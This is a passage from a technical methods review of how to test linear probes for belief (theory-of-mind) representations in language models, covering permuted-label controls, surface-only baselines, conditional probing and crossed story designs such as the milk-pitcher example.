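| Story contains "does not see" | 0 true, 50 false | about 25 true, 25 false |
| Story does not contain it | 50 true, 0 false | about 25 true, 25 false |

A detector for "does not see" scores 100% on the real labels and about 50% on the permuted ones. Its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible with two equally common labels. A probe that detected what each character believes would get the same scores, and so would a probe that compares two cues in the milk-pitcher data. Chance accuracy on permuted labels is therefore not evidence that a probe is free of spurious correlations.

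*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) makes the same inference about probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. Because performance falls to near chance with permuted labels, it concludes that the probes detect correctness rather than "spurious structure in the hidden states". But if wording correlated with correctness in the training data, permuting the labels would have removed that correlation too.

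Bortoletto and colleagues also infer that high-dimensional probes can't learn random labels, but their control doesn't test this. A probe that had memorised every training label would still score 50% on the test set, because the permuted belief labels there have no connection to the training data. In Hewitt and Liang's task, by contrast, a memorised word keeps its label in the test sentences.

The Llama-2 probes probably could have memorised arbitrary labels. A linear probe with d inputs can fit any assignment of two labels to up to d + 1 points, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. BigToM's 200 templates, with four items each, give at most 800 examples, while Llama-2's activations have at least 4,096 dimensions.

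Bortoletto and colleagues report direct evidence of overfitting in their appendix. In the early layers, accuracy on the real protagonist labels was worse than chance. When they cut training from 1,000 iterations to fewer than 10 for one model, accuracy returned to chance. They also found that Zhu and colleagues' code raises any score below 50% to 50%, which would hide the problem. Ordinary overfitting should lead to chance accuracy, not less, so leakage of near-duplicates from a random split is a better explanation. A probe that stops training early has not yet memorised the near-duplicates, so they can't lower its accuracy.

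The permuted-label control doesn't help compare models either. If every model scores 50% on permuted labels, selectivity is accuracy minus 50 points, so the models rank in the same order. If bigger models score higher, that may reflect better representations of beliefs, but it may also reflect better representations of wording and of combinations of cues.

Restricting a probe to the top principal components does not help separate belief from wording either. A probe with fewer inputs can memorise less, but the directions with the most variation may carry obvious surface features. In Sam Marks's experiment, the top few directions carried single cues but not their combination, so keeping only the top components could preserve a cue and discard something subtler.

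### What permuted labels can show

A permuted-label control is still worth running. If a probe scores well above chance on permuted labels, the experiment has a flaw, such as selecting features using the test labels. If it scores at chance on them and well above chance on the real labels, its accuracy depends on some relationship between the activations and the real labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its shuffled-label control only as a check on the association between labels and representations, and adds a separate control that uses only the text.

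Permuting the labels also preserves how common each one is. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) instead gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions about images a random answer, with A, B, C and D equally likely. The correct answers are not equally common: A is right 71 times and D only 23 times. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered A would score 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control, for a selectivity of 12 points. The paper reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. The first result is too large for this imbalance to explain, but the imbalance could explain a small positive selectivity at the second, so such a result would not show that the activations there contain anything about the answer.

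### Random labels for whole scenarios

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign labels randomly, but every occurrence of a word gets the same label. To keep that structure in belief data, researchers need a unit that recurs. One candidate is the scenario. Each scenario would get a random label, so all four versions of Noor's story would share the same one.

This control measures whether a probe can recognise a scenario it has seen before. If a random split puts 80% of the items in the training data, about 99% of test items will have at least one other item from the same scenario there. A probe that recognises every scenario it has seen would then score almost 100% on the control. With a split grouped by scenario, it would score 50%.

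For the protagonist label in the milk-pitcher data, it would be wrong to subtract the control score from the real one. Each scenario has two "true" items and two "false" ones, so recognising the scenario doesn't help predict the real label. The control is more useful where a label stays the same throughout a scenario. In the camping negotiations that Jafari and colleagues studied, assigning each camper a random order of priorities would show how much a method can gain by recognising the negotiation.

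*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar control to brain recordings. It permutes diagnoses between participants, so that all recordings from one person keep a common label. A probe for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.517 over 100 permutations. The permuted scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.106, and about nine of the 100 permutations scored at least as high as the real diagnoses (p = 0.099). The same caution applies to belief data, where 800 items from 200 scenarios provide less evidence than 800 independent stories.

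### Labels fixed by position

A control can also target one suspected cue. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled for position in a text in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which studies a model's written reasoning rather than belief. They copied the activations at one reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. They then trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the activations.

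Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls:

- In the origin control, every position gets one random label, which applies to all questions. A probe can learn these labels only by working out where in the reasoning the activations came from.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among activations from the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the activations.

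They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random successful case a higher score than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages over 25 reasoning tasks were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
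| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well a probe can use position, and the within-position control measures how much position helps with the real labels. For example, on a task about tracking three objects, Qwen's probe reached about 0.71 on the origin control but only 0.53 on the within-position control, so position was easy to read from the activations but predicted success poorly.

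Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causes. This is good evidence that the probes use more than position. They might still use another cue, such as signs that a question is easy, because the shuffling also breaks the link between such cues and the labels. The control probes were also at a slight disadvantage, since they used the regularisation strength that worked best for the real labels.

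*Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one text to another, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. A probe can still use position to predict the labels, so chance is often the wrong baseline for this type of control. On one task with six possible labels, uniform guessing would give 16.7% accuracy and guessing from position alone gives 17.7%, which the control probes matched almost exactly. The gap is small here, but it would be large in a dataset where position was a strong cue.

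### Shuffling among stories with the same cue

No published belief-probing study appears to have used a control like the within-position one, but it would be easy to build. Researchers could group the stories by a suspected cue and shuffle the labels only within each group.

In the earlier imaginary dataset, a detector for "not" was right about 91 of 100 stories. Of the 49 stories containing the word, 45 have the label "false", and of the 51 others, 46 have the label "true". Shuffling the labels within each group leaves these counts unchanged, so the detector still scores 91%. If nothing else predicts the shuffled labels, no probe can be expected to do better.

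| What the probe detects | Real labels | Free permutation | Selectivity | Shuffled within groups | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "not" | 91% | 50% | 41 | 91% | 0 |
| The character's belief | 100% | 50% | 50 | 91% | 9 |

Shuffling the labels freely makes both probes look highly selective. Shuffling them only within groups reduces the word detector's selectivity to zero and the belief probe's to 9 points, which come from the nine stories where the word and the belief disagree.

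If there were no such stories, every label in a group would be the same, so shuffling within groups would change nothing. Even a probe that detected beliefs perfectly would have a selectivity of zero, which is the right result because the dataset contains no evidence that could separate the two explanations. The same thing happens in the milk-pitcher data if researchers group items by both whether the character sees the change and whether the statement matches the final state of the world, because each of the four groups has a single protagonist label. No rearrangement of labels can rule out that the probe uses a combination of those cues, so researchers would need different stories.

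This control also works only for cues that someone has thought of.

### Do random labels isolate the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned whether control accuracy therefore measures the probe alone. They compared ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, so that the language model itself outputs the label. They tested the methods on part-of-speech tagging with GPT-2, and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

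| Method | Trained: real task | Trained: control | Random: real task | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Non-linear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prefix is the least selective method by Hewitt and Liang's measure, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random model, which has learned nothing about grammar, the prefix does barely better than always choosing the most common tag, while both probes do much better. The prefix therefore learns the most by itself according to the first check, but the least according to the second.

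Li and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that control scores fall for all three methods when the weights are random. This suggests that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's random tag, and some activations make recognition easier than others do.

Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that control accuracy depends partly on the activations. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second. It scored about 76% with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so random weights don't always make memorising harder. Hewitt and Liang used these differences to compare layers, which assumes that the activations affect control accuracy.

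Selectivity is still useful despite this objection, but a low value can mean either that the probe is too flexible or that the activations preserve the words unusually well. Belief probes face the same ambiguity with scenario labels. A high score on those labels might mean only that the activations clearly encode which story the model has read, and the model could also represent what Noor believes.

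### Selecting the best head

Researchers who probe every layer or attention head usually report the best ones. With enough probes, some will score well by luck, so the control has to include the selection. Suppose that none of the probes has learned anything and that researchers test each on 200 items with equally common labels. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about:

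| Number of probes | Best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 80 (layers in Llama-2-70B) | 59% |
| 1,024 (heads in Mistral-7B) | 61% |
| 5,120 (heads in Llama-2-70B) | 63% |

Real heads and layers share information, so the true figures would be lower. The effect appears in practice in the medical study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. With permuted labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, slightly below chance, but the best layer for each of 16 combinations of model and writing style averaged 0.557, with a maximum of 0.622. The real labels gave between 0.71 and 0.77, so the finding holds, but 0.557 is a fairer comparison for a best-layer score than 0.488.

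For a complete control, researchers would permute the labels, train a probe on each of the 1,024 heads, choose the best head by the usual rule and record its score. They would do this perhaps 100 times. If k of the R permutations score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(R + 1). The permutations should keep each scenario's items together, for the same reason that the brain-recording study kept each participant's recordings together.

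Choosing the best layer matters little for the 80% accuracy that Bortoletto and colleagues found in Llama-2-13B, but more for the 60% they found in Pythia-12B. With 200 test items, the best of Pythia-12B's 36 layers could be expected to reach about 57% by luck if the layers were independent.

Selecting the best head also matters for Zhu and colleagues, whose best head averaged 78.3%. That score is too far above 50% to be luck, but it should be compared with the 75% that a linear probe can reach from two separate cues. If all 32 heads in a layer had a true accuracy of 75%, the best would score about 78% on average, even with 800 independent test items. Averaging over many random splits of the same stories doesn't remove this kind of luck. Heads in one layer are far from independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the best head exceeded 75% by only 3.3 points. Permuting the labels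 can't show whether selection explains that difference, because it lowers the baseline to 50%. Choosing the head on one set of scenarios and measuring its accuracy on another would remove the advantage of selection.

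## Baselines that see only the words

Unlike a control task, which keeps the activations and changes the labels, a surface-only baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the activations with something simpler, such as a list of the words in the story. The baseline's accuracy shows how well one can predict the labels without the model's contextual processing, meaning everything the model computes by relating words to one another.

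### Counting words

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes that detect unsafe requests, describes a good basic procedure. It represents each request by how often each vocabulary word occurs, giving less weight to words that are common across requests (TF-IDF). It then trains the same kind of logistic regression as the probe, on the same data splits. Other versions add pairs of adjacent words, use sequences of three to five characters, or use only the length of the text. The paper is right to compare its probes with the best of these classifiers, because a weak baseline makes any probe look good.

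Such a baseline can change how we interpret a probe's accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to recognise which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing. But word counts alone gave 54.6% accuracy, achieving 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. This is to be expected, since a description labelled "afraid" may well contain the word "scared".

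Probes sometimes outperform text-only baselines more clearly. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classified requests by the capabilities a model would need to fulfil them, and included 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On these, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1%, while a classifier using short word sequences and another using sentence embeddings each scored about 62%.

A word-count baseline can detect "not", "considerate" or any other word that occurs more often with one label, but not the order of the words. Rivière and colleagues used passages about David's wine that mention each location exactly twice, so counting the location words doesn't show where the wine started.

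A linear classifier trained on word counts also cannot learn a label that depends on whether two cues agree, such as the protagonist label in the milk-pitcher data. It gives "not" a single weight, but the word would have to count towards "true" for one statement about Noor's milk and towards "false" for the other, so the classifier performs at chance on balanced data. A researcher who compared this baseline with the 78.3% accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' probe might attribute the 28-point difference to a representation of belief, even though the baseline could not have used the most obvious shortcut.

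Adding pairs of adjacent words helps with local order. These pairs distinguish "loves almond" from "loves oat" in the story about Tom's coffee, where single words are useless. But no adjacent pair connects the end of Noor's story with the statement that follows it. A baseline could include pairs of words from anywhere in the text, but pairing "not" with "almond" doesn't help in a new scenario about wilting flowers.

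A better baseline for these data would include the product of the two cues, s·m. As before, s is +1 if the character sees the change and −1 if not, and m is +1 if the statement matches the final state of the world and −1 if not. The product is +1 exactly when the protagonist label is true, so even a linear classifier given the product would label every item correctly. A short program could compute the product for most stories.

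### Averaged word vectors

Static word embeddings capture similarities between words, such as "flaws" and "mistakes", that word counts miss. An embedding is a vector that researchers compute for each word from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses have similar vectors. A word's vector is the same in every sentence. The baseline represents a story by averaging the vectors of its words.

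A linear classifier on this average is still a word counter of a kind. If v₁, …, vₙ are the vectors of the n words in a story and w is the classifier's weight vector, its score is

w · (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = (w · v₁ + … + w · vₙ)/n

apart from a constant. Each word again contributes a fixed amount, but similar words now contribute similar amounts. The classifier can therefore respond to synonyms it never met in training, which a bag of words can't do. It remains blind to order, and it can't detect whether two cues agree.

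Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used this baseline to re-examine several published claims. One was that 25 language models have a direction in their activations that separates descriptions of pain from control sentences. The scores below are AUROCs, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Pain against controls |
|---|---|
| Keywords and other surface features | 0.73 |
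| Averaged static embeddings | 0.85–0.88 |
| Activations of 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 |

An earlier review used only the first baseline and concluded that the separation was not lexical, but static embeddings close about half of the remaining gap. The language models also separated pain from intense positive experiences, which static embeddings did only weakly (0.66–0.71).

Barenholtz also tested stories that a language model wrote after being told to convey an emotion without naming it or using a synonym. Averaged embeddings still identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Excluding a word still leaves other words that tend to appear with it. The same may be true of belief stories. If a writer removes "does not see" but sends every unaware character to a storeroom, a garden or a meeting, the vectors for those words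 could still predict who missed the change.

### Part of the story

Another kind of baseline withholds some of the text. A researcher might give a classifier only the statement, only the last sentence or only the characters' names. The classifier can be as powerful as a full language model, because the missing text contains evidence needed to work out the belief. If it succeeds anyway, the remaining text must contain a cue.

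A statement-only baseline would show how accurately a probe could predict the oracle label by recognising descriptions of bad outcomes, such as wilted flowers. For the protagonist label in the milk-pitcher data, a baseline given only the story or only the statement would not exceed 50% accuracy, because the two-cue shortcut needs both.

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, ran a related check on belief probes for models that process images and text. In their data, the correct caption for a false-belief scene contained an extra clause about the character's ignorance. To measure how accurate a probe could be from this clause alone, they inserted it into captions for true-belief scenes, where nobody's perspective had changed. Accuracy was near chance. When they instead removed the clause and a difference in camera view, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original.

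This is good evidence that the probes didn't depend on that clause, but weaker evidence that they didn't depend on wording at all. As the researchers describe it, the second test left the probe only the contrast between true and false captions to use. A classifier trained on the captions without the images would show how well their wording alone predicts the labels.

### An untrained copy of the network

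Unlike these baselines, an untrained copy of the language model passes the text through the same architecture, but with random weights. It therefore mixes information from different words in ways that training has not shaped. A probe on its activations can detect words, positions and text length, and perhaps some combinations of them.

Belinkov notes that even random features hold much information that probes can decode. The amount depends on the task and on what the researcher randomises. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) randomised all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and trained four kinds of probe to recognise true statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Random weights contain no knowledge of animals, and the statements' wording evidently wasn't enough for the probes to tell which were true.

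Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the trained word vectors of the older language model ELMo and randomised only the layers above them. The accuracies for the first of those layers were:

| Task | Word vectors alone | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
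| Relation between two nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For parts of speech and relations, an untrained layer accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over word vectors. If the trained layer had been compared only with word vectors, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from training. The untrained layer is a stronger baseline when it keeps the trained word vectors, because similar words then start with similar activations.

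An untrained copy of a model may lack combinations of surface cues that the trained model has learned to compute, as Sam Marks's shuffled model lacked the XOR of "Alice" and "not". If a belief probe does better on the trained model than on the untrained copy, the reason may be one of these combinations.

### Predicting a model's own beliefs

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reported that models can often monitor which beliefs are active inside them. This claim is about a model's own beliefs rather than a character's, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested it with a partial-input baseline.

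Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used prompts containing a false claim that contradicts what the model has learned. One prompt includes the claim, attributed to an encyclopedia, that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, followed by the question of who manufactured it. The model has learned that Nissan did. To measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's reasoning, the researchers copied activations into a separate, neutral prompt and checked whether the model then mentioned "Nissan" or "Fiat". An answer's dominance is the share of layers and reasoning steps for which it appeared.

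Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high. They showed each model 30 labelled prompts, ten for each level, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label the rest. On these factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B was right 46% to 54% of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers saw no superficial pattern in the prompts that could explain this.

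Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on nothing but the uncontextualised embeddings of two names, taken before the model's first layer. The names were either the subject and the false answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat) or the two competing answers (Nissan and Fiat). The probes had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they had no information about whether a claim came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous post. Singh and colleagues divided 900 examples equally between training and test data, in 15 random splits. With the three levels equally common in the test data, the accuracies were:

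| Method | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Probe on true and false answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The probes matched or beat the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suggest that the names reveal something simple, such as how often they occur in training text, which affects both how well a model knows a fact and how easily a prompt can override it. If so, a model could predict the labels from the names without monitoring its own states.

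The comparison may favour the probes. The 900 examples appear to be 300 questions, each written as a bare assertion, with a reliable source and with an unreliable one. All three versions contain the same two names. If the random splits ignored this, about 75% of test items had another version of the same question in the training data, and the probe could have memorised pairs of names. The models were given only 30 examples, so they could rarely have done the same. Splitting the data by question would show how much this matters. However, Singh and colleagues got a similar result in a second experiment, which used individual sentences about everyday conduct and took its labels from the main direction of variation in the activations.

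Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected activations for the false answer while leaving the prompt unchanged. Gemma then rated that answer's dominance as high on 47% of prompts, up from 17%. This shows that the ratings depend on the activations, but Singh and colleagues point out that the same would happen if the model computed its ratings from the names and the injection disturbed its representation of them.

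### What the activations add

A probe can fail to beat a baseline and still detect information the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of activations that encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on these activations would score worse than a baseline that predicts each word's usual part of speech, but the two together would score better than either alone. Conditional probing measures how much the activations add to the baseline.

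Let Y be the label, B the baseline features and A the activations. Choose a family V of classifiers, such as all linear probes. The conditional entropy H_V(Y | B) is the lowest average loss that any classifier in V can reach when it predicts Y from B. The loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the right label, so a fair guess between two labels costs 1 bit. The information that the activations add is

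I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A).

To estimate how much the activations improve prediction over the baseline features, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline features alone and another on both, then subtracts the second probe's test loss from the first's.

In an invented example, two models process the earlier set of 100 stories, in which the word "not" predicts the label 91% of the time. Model 1's activations encode only whether the story contains "not", except that they indicate the correct label in one of the four stories where the word is misleading. Model 2's activations contain a noisy record of the character's belief, which is right 92% of the time both in stories with "not" and in stories without it.

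| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "not" | 91% | 0.436 |
| Model 1's activations | 92% | 0.399 |
| Model 2's activations | 92% | 0.402 |
| "Not" and model 1's activations | 92% | 0.398 |
| "Not" and model 2's activations | 92% | 0.215 |

Both probes look strong, though neither beats the baseline by much. Model 1's activations add only 0.436 − 0.398 = 0.038 bits to the information the word already provides, while model 2's add 0.221 bits. This difference appears in the loss but not in the accuracy, even when the classifier has both inputs. When the word and model 2's record of the belief agree, they justify much more confidence than either alone, which lowers the loss.

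Hewitt and colleagues used the input word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model, as the baseline. An ordinary comparison suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the model's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors faded, while the rest persisted into deeper layers.

Testing whether static embeddings improve on a model's activations doesn't show how much the activations improve on the embeddings. Barenholtz found that appending static embeddings to Llama 2's activations barely improved predictions of where places are, which means that the activations already contained the embeddings' useful information. The activations also added a good deal to it, explaining 88% of the variance in latitude and longitude, compared with only about half for the static embeddings.

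Description-length probing addresses a different problem, memorisation by the probe. Voita and Titov measure how many bits it would take to transmit all the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe or to learn it from examples. A probe that memorises the labels needs a long description even if it is accurate. On ELMo's word vectors, their probe scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 267 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 163. The method is therefore a useful alternative to selectivity, but it doesn't expose surface cues, because a rule such as "false if the story contains 'not'" takes very few bits to describe.

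### Strong and weak baselines

If a baseline does as well as a probe, the dataset can't show what the probe detects. In the milk-pitcher data, a baseline that includes the product s·m leaves no uncertainty about the protagonist label, so H_V(Y | B) is zero and no activations can add information about it. This would be true even if the model represented Noor's belief perfectly. Barenholtz makes the same point about his own results, which he does not take as evidence that language models lack internal models of the world.

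If the baseline includes the cues s and m but not their product, a linear classifier's loss on balanced data stays at 1 bit. Any success by a linear probe then counts as added information, even if it comes only from the agreement between the cues and not from Noor's belief.

A baseline that fails rules out only the cues it could have used. A word-count classifier with 50% accuracy doesn't rule out a cue in the order of events, and a statement-only classifier with 50% accuracy doesn't rule out a cue that depends on both the statement and the story. If a baseline is powerful enough, its success also becomes hard to interpret. *Structured but Silent* uses sentence embeddings from a neural network that itself processes words in context. If such embeddings predicted belief labels well, they might encode a shortcut, but they might also encode what the characters believe.

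## Rewriting stories so that cue and mental state come apart

When a surface-only baseline does as well as a probe, researchers need new stories in which the cue and the mental state point to different answers. They usually write these by modifying existing stories.

### Ullman's alterations

Ullman (2023) introduced this kind of test for language models in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Another researcher had reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman took two of the stories and changed them so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what the character believes or thinks:

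| Change to the story | Correct answer | Probability of "chocolate" or "basket" |
|---|---|---|
| Sam: none | chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes her | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| John: none | basket | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | box | 94% |
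| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

Sam learns about the popcorn from the friend's warning, and John learns about the move from Mark's phone call, so both have true beliefs about something they never saw. A rule that attributes a false belief to anyone who hasn't seen the facts firsthand gives the wrong answer for both stories.

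These results show that GPT-3.5 failed, but not which cue caused the failure. Even after Mark's phone call, John's story still ends with "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." A model that relied on this sentence would choose the basket, and even a careful human reader might hesitate. Ullman did not vary this sentence separately.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models still have this problem. According to van Duijn and colleagues, frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can still fail after simple changes to the test format.

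Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of one such failure in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They used 14 stories about transparent containers, including one in which Anna finds ice cream in a container labelled "jam", and changed a few words at a time. With two options, guessing would give 50%:

| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
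| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| She instead recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She instead visualizes what is inside | 56% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes its contents. They added the last two versions because their successful edit also made the story longer, put more text between the label and the answer, and mentioned a mental state. The version about recognizing the label makes the same changes but raised accuracy by only 7 points. The version about visualizing the contents raised it by 35 points, about half the improvement from the successful edit, but it is not a pure control because it hints that Anna knows what is inside.

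### A crossed version of Noor's story

A crossed design includes every combination of the features that vary, so it can show whether a probe combines two cues, which changing one feature at a time can't. To build one, a researcher lists the cues that might predict the label, finds two wordings for each, and writes a version of the story for every combination. The researcher then works out the correct label for each version and checks that no cue predicts it.

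In Noor's story, the obvious cues are the words "does not see", the milk mentioned last, the name of the milk and whether the statement matches what is really in the pitcher. The story also needs some evidence other than sight, or seeing will always settle what Noor believes. One version might read:

"The café stocks only oat milk and almond milk. Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, her coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor does not see him do it. He tells her, 'That isn't the milk you think it is,' and she believes him."

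Noor misses the swap here but ends up with a true belief. Five parts of the item vary:

| Part | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| What Noor sees | "sees him do it" | "does not see him do it" |
| The coworker's remark | "That isn't the milk you think it is" | "That isn't the cup you think it is" |
| Order of the milks | "swaps the oat milk for almond milk" | "swaps in almond milk for the oat milk" |
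| Original milk | oat | almond |
| Statement | the pitcher contains oat milk | the pitcher contains almond milk |

This gives 2⁵ = 32 items. The remark about the cup leaves Noor's belief about the milk unchanged, while the remark about the milk reverses it. If she saw the swap, the remark about the milk is a joke her coworker plays on her, and she ends up with a false belief about something she witnessed. The two remarks differ by one word, so a probe cannot infer her belief from length or the word "think".

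The next table shows how often four rules would give the right protagonist label. The recency rule labels a statement "true" if it names the last-mentioned milk, and the reality rule labels it "true" if it names the milk in the pitcher. The seeing rule gives the same label as the reality rule if Noor sees the swap and the opposite label if she doesn't.

| Noor sees the swap | Remark is about | Noor believes the pitcher contains | Recency rule | Reality rule | Seeing rule | Belief |
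|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | the cup | the new milk | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| no | the cup | the original milk | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| yes | the milk | the original milk | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| no | the milk | the new milk | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The seeing rule is the two-cue shortcut that labels every item in the original milk-pitcher data correctly. As before, s is +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 otherwise, and m is +1 if the statement matches the contents of the pitcher and −1 otherwise. Let r be +1 if the remark is about the cup and −1 if it is about the milk. The protagonist label, where +1 means "true", was s·m in the original data and is s·r·m here. The two products agree only when r is +1, which is half the time. A probe that computes s·m and ignores the remark therefore does no better than chance.

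The crossing doesn't lower the 75% ceiling for a linear probe that detects the relevant facts separately. The combinations of three facts form the eight corners of a box. Each of the six faces has the same pattern as the original four items, with matching labels at diagonally opposite corners, so a flat boundary misclassifies at least one corner of each face. Each corner belongs to three faces, so the boundary misclassifies at least two of the eight corners, which limits accuracy to 75%.

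A researcher should also give the items to human readers before using them. Some people may doubt that Noor would trust her coworker over what she saw herself, and if readers disagree about what she believes, the item has no reliable label.

Trott and colleagues crossed four features in their passages about David's wine, but David's knowledge always depended on whether he witnessed the move. Their design therefore separates his knowledge from the verb and word order, but not from whether he was in the room.

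### Accuracy for each combination

The seeing rule is always right in two rows of the table and always wrong in the other two, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Readers can distinguish the rule from guessing only if they see the accuracy for each combination.

Steele and colleagues vary word order in stories where Carol sees either Anna or Ben paint a cup. They report an order gap, the difference in accuracy between stories in which the painter she saw acts last and those in which that painter acts first. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its order gap was 28 points. If both orders were equally common, it scored nearly 100% in one and about 73% in the other. On questions about what one character thinks another believes about an object's location, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 57% and 65%. Its order gap was 60 to 70 points, which shows that it was mostly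 choosing by position rather than guessing at random.

Rivière and colleagues tested whether a model connects a belief to the right person. They changed the name in the last sentence of the 192 crossed passages, so that the sentence was about the character who moved the object. The test resembles Ullman's question about Mark, but uses balanced passages. The mover always knows where the object is, yet Olmo 2 13B's answers depended on whether the *other* character had seen the move and on whether the passage used "thinks". A belief probe could make the same mistake by detecting that somebody in the story is ignorant, without detecting who. Adding statements about what Noor's coworker believes would reveal this mistake, because the coworker always knows what is in the pitcher.

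An average can also hide changes during training. Late in the first stage, Olmo 2 13B's accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief passages with "thinks", just as it rose on some false-belief passages. The true-belief passages should have been easy, since the character knows everything the reader knows. The model had apparently become more likely to attribute false beliefs, whether or not the story justified them.

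Reporting every combination requires more scenarios. With 12 scenarios, each of the 16 versions has only 12 passages, so a single error changes accuracy on that version by 8 points.

### Two colours to prevent copying

Steele and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, makes the most developed use of rewritten stories to examine how models represent beliefs. Every test of whether a model infers a belief includes two colours, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour in the text. The researchers also randomised the order of the clauses, so always repeating the last colour doesn't work either.

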